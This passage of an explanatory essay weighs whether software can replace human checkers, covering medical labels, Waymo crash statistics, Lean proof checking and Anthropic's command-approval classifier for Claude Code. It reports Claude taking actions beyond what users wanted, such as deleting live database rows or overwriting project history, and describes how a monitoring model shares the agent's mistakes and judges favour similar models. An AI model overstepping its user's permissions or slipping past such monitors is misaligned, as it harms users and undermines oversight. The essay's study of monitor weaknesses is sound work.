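All these methods count errors, which requires knowing the right answer. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives the example of myeloma, a blood cancer. One diagnostic criterion is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, but specialists disagree about which borderline cells are plasma cells. Developers often label these cells by a panel's majority vote, which erases the disagreement. A program that then scores 94% has agreed with the panel 94% of the time, but it might be right more or less often than that.

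Disagreement among the experts limits how low an error rate anyone can demonstrate. If the panel's answers are wrong in 3% of cases, a perfect program would appear to be wrong in 3%, and a program that copied the panel's mistakes would appear perfect. Testing more cases doesn't fix this. Gitau suggests recording how the experts' opinions divided instead of a single answer. A program would then lose marks for overconfidence if it was certain about a cell that split the experts evenly.

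Later evidence, such as a biopsy or the course of the disease, sometimes shows whether the program was right. Otherwise, the fairest test may be whether the program disagrees with experts more than they disagree with each other. A program that passes could still fail on one kind of case. Gitau warns that good average results can hide failure on plasmablastic cells, an unusual form most common in aggressive disease.

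### Better than whom?

Waymo compares its cars with all the people who drive in the same places, including the drunk and distracted. Alcohol was involved in 41% of fatal crashes in the figures that Kalra and Paddock cite, so a careful driver could reasonably want a stricter comparison. If sober, attentive drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 64%. The half rate is only an illustration, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. Waymo has tested its software against a model of such a driver, but it can't calculate that driver's real crash rate.

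Waymo's cars are also newer than most. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Driverless cars replace all sorts of drivers, so the average driver is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to allow them at all. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that a lower standard could save more lives overall, because the cars would improve faster once they were on the road, but warns that a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. The passengers and pedestrians who bear the extra risk in the meantime may not be the ones who benefit later.

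A program should be held to the standard of the best person only where that person is available. A patient who would otherwise see a leading specialist is worse off with a program that only matches the average doctor, but the access argument supports a lower standard for a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

The most relevant comparison when deciding whether to remove a checker is between the machine alone and the machine with its checker. Being safer than people doesn't justify removing the checker if the machine and checker together would be safer still. The number of cases needed to compare them depends on how much checking changes the error rate. In the first section's example, checking raised a machine's error rate from 1% to 2.48%. A randomised trial with about 1,200 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If checking instead lowered the rate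 from 1% to 0.9%, the trial would need about 150,000 cases in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

Waymo's published record doesn't compare the safety of its cars with and without a human supervisor. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, 25 happened with a person supervising the car. IIHS doesn't give the distance those cars drove, so its figures can't show whether supervision made them safer.

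## Can software take over the checking?

An organisation that stops using human checkers can use a second program to check the output of the first. This is still full automation. Its safety depends on how many mistakes the second program catches, and especially on whether it catches the kinds the first program tends to make.

### Approving commands in place of the user

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Most of those commands are harmless, but a bad one could delete a company's customer records. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why, in August 2026, the company began using a classifier for most of those approvals. The classifier is a language model that allows or blocks each command.

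Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the on-screen text of one approval request to show a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

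The published counts also show how far the two overlapped.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that the classifier missed were therefore harder for people to catch too, and testers paying this little attention were almost useless as a backup.

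Programmers working on their own projects might do better. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no files of their own to lose, although they knew someone was evaluating them. Anthropic says that real users approve 97% of requests and suspects that many click without reading. But most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work. Some of those plans may contain no mistakes but not be what the user wanted. Still, people seem to pay more attention when deciding what the software should do than when approving the hundredth command in a row.

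A fair comparison must also include the classifier's false alarms, which the August study did not report. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

If 10 out of 10,000 commands were dangerous, the classifier at those rates would stop about eight, let two through and block 40 harmless ones. A person who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands would stop about one. The classifier would make 42 errors, compared with 10 if every command ran unchecked, so it would be worse than no check if all errors counted equally. But a wrong block usually does little harm, because Claude receives the reason and tries another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user.

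Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. It looked for serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier.

This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own settings, and people who approve commands by hand may work on riskier projects. Also, a language model graded the harm, and if it missed the same kinds of harm as the classifier, the sessions with the classifier would look safer than they were.

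Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It sells Claude Code, and it reports that business customers who adopted the classifier complete about 25% more code changes. But it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. In an earlier post, it conceded that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who already reads every command carefully. The experiment makes a good case for replacing a person who clicks "approve" out of habit, but it did not test a careful reviewer with time to look at each command.

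### When the second program makes the same mistakes

Suppose a program that inspects photographs of bridges misses 10% of faults, and a second program that checks its work also misses 10%. If their errors are independent, the second program misses a tenth of the faults the first one missed, so together they miss 1% of all faults. But if the second program misses 60% of the faults the first one missed, together they miss 6%.

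| Out of 1,000 faults | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| The first program misses | 100 | 100 |
| The second program misses, among those 100 | 10 | 60 |
| The second program misses, among the other 900 | 90 | 40 |
| The second program misses in total | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 60 |

The second program's overall miss rate is 10% in both columns, so a buyer who saw only that figure could not tell which column applied. The buyer would need to test the second program on faults the first is known to have missed and count how many it catches.

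Language models tend to make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and their developers use similar training methods. Some questions also mislead any reader.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because two accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore compared the models' actual agreement with the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy whose mistakes were independent:

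**similarity = (actual agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)**

If two models each get 90% of four-option questions right and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions and they will pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so we would expect them to agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 88%, that is 6.7 points more than expected, out of a possible 18.7, which gives a similarity of about 0.36. Independent models would score 0 and identical ones would score 1. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so it can detect similarity between models that pick different answers.

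Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a second model of similar quality will catch a smaller share of them. The study dates from early 2025, so it doesn't measure how similar the mistakes of today's models are.

It also found that language models used as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A hospital that used one model to grade another could therefore get too favourable a result. If it chose its checking software by those grades, it might choose the program most likely to repeat the grading model's mistakes.

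The 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test show how such an error can happen. Claude models had attempted the actions, and another Claude model, the classifier, checked them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A classifier that reads the request just as loosely will let the command through.

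The classifier missed 17% of those real actions, compared with 11% of the commands planted in the August experiment. The difference may be due to chance, because with only 52 real actions the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be due to changes Anthropic made to the classifier between the two tests. But if the planted commands were more obvious than real mistakes, the August result understates how often the classifier misses real ones.

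Giving a checker different information can make its errors more independent. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the commands, but not Claude's own explanations or the results of earlier commands. Claude's explanations therefore can't lead it to approve a risky command. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on the real actions. But without them, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked the name up or invented it.

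Using a model from another company may also help, but Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve.

### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, software other than a language model can do the checking. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this, accepting a step only if it follows by a fixed rule from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved.

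The kernel has not learned from data, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's mistakes. A convincing tone or a well-known conclusion does not affect its result. If the kernel works correctly, it rejects every invalid proof, and it rejects a valid one only if it runs out of time or memory.

Formal proofs used to take people years to write. According to Hales, the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 working years and came to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days. Nobody could check work at that speed by reading it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would fill 60,000 pages in ordinary prose, and a mathematician who read 20 pages a day would need 3,000 days to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann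 Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

That did not remove people from the process. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) lists four conditions that had to hold before anyone could call the proof correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems.

| What had to be true | How the communities confirmed it |
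|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves that statement and not a different one | Two independent programs compared the statements |
| The proof is valid | Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers accepted it |

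Software did most of the checking in the last three rows. The first row needed people who understood the mathematics, because no program can determine whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. It holds that every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on has a real part of ½. If someone forgot to exclude those numbers, the formal statement would be false and would have no valid proof. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because the kernel would accept a proof of it. For example, a statement that covered only zeros up to a certain height would be true, but it would follow from calculations that mathematicians did long ago.

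Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, published a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib 16 months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof. Someone could still have changed a definition that the statement relies on, but Sutherland found that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. He also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, because someone could have added an axiom that assumed what the proof was supposed to establish.

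Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so a Claude model helped to check a proof that Claude had helped to write. The model only operated the checkers, and other people repeated the work. Its involvement would have been a serious weakness if it had judged the argument itself.

A checker can also have faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about using Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false proof. It therefore helped to have several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also have a mathematical guarantee of their own, which is that neither will let an invalid proof through as long as set theory itself is sound.

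#### When the code proves something else

Xena gives an example of a statement that looks right but is false. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A beginner might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, because compiling shows only that Lean can read it.

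Something similar can happen in published work. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the code proved only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer had checked its main claim. The papers without code are riskier still, and three have already been retracted because of a sign error.

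Reading the statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them not in Mathlib. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement is correct was that Axiom's code proves it. The proof does provide some evidence, because a random mistake in a definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. It offers less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

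### Which decisions have such a test?

Parts of many high-stakes decisions can be tested mechanically, but usually not the part that people disagree about.

| Decision | What a program could confirm at the time | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a prescription | The drug is on the permitted list and the dose is unchanged | Whether the drug still suits the patient |
| Finding benefit fraud | The calculation follows the agency's rule | Whether the claimant meant to mislead, and whether the rule is right |
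| Filing a legal brief | Each cited case exists and the quotations match | Whether the cases support the argument, and what the brief leaves out |
| Reading a mammogram | The images are complete and belong to the right woman | Whether she has cancer |
| Sentencing an offender | The term is within the legal limits | What the offender deserves |

The checks in the middle column are still useful, and it makes little sense to have people do them by hand. A program that rejects any renewal for a controlled drug will be as reliable on the ten-thousandth request as on the first, whereas a tired doctor may miss one.

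Michigan's fraud system shows the danger of relying on automated checkers alone. A perfect checker could have confirmed that the software averaged people's wages exactly as the agency's rule required, and many of the findings would still have been wrong. The mistake was in what the agency asked the software to establish, as with a badly worded theorem.

Diagnosis and sentencing lack a complete test for different reasons. Nobody can confirm a diagnosis from the scan alone, but later evidence often shows whether it was right, so researchers can eventually count the errors a second program missed, including those both programs made. A hospital could then use that count to decide whether software should do the checking.

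No later event will show that four years was the correct prison sentence. Agreement between two models shows only that they weigh cases similarly, perhaps because both learned from the same past judgments. Software could still flag sentences far outside the usual range, which would help reduce inconsistency between judges, but it could not distinguish a judge's mistake from justified mercy.

When a decision cannot be tested, designers may be able to make mistakes easier to undo. Anthropic lets Claude edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, because programmers keep a record of every version and can review the changes later. The classifier mainly checks actions that could do real damage, such as deleting shared data. A benefits agency could similarly continue payments until the claimant has had a hearing, but the harm from a missed cancer or a bombing cannot be made reversible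 in this way.

### Code that still needs a person

Most software is harder to check automatically than a proof but easier than a diagnosis, because automatic tests can immediately check only part of it. AI companies have the skill and the motive to automate this checking, so their practice is a useful guide to how far automation has gone.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported that month.

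The 88% figure counts telling an AI agent which feature to build as steering it, even if the person never reads the code, so it does not measure how often a human reviewer found a mistake. It does suggest that the company's AI could complete only about one change in eight without help, even with automatic tests available.

OpenAI has reported comparable results. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks. Software may therefore be ready to monitor some work before it can do all of it, but a monitor that fails on about a fifth of its checks would need a backup wherever a missed fault could have serious consequences.

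These figures may soon be out of date. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).
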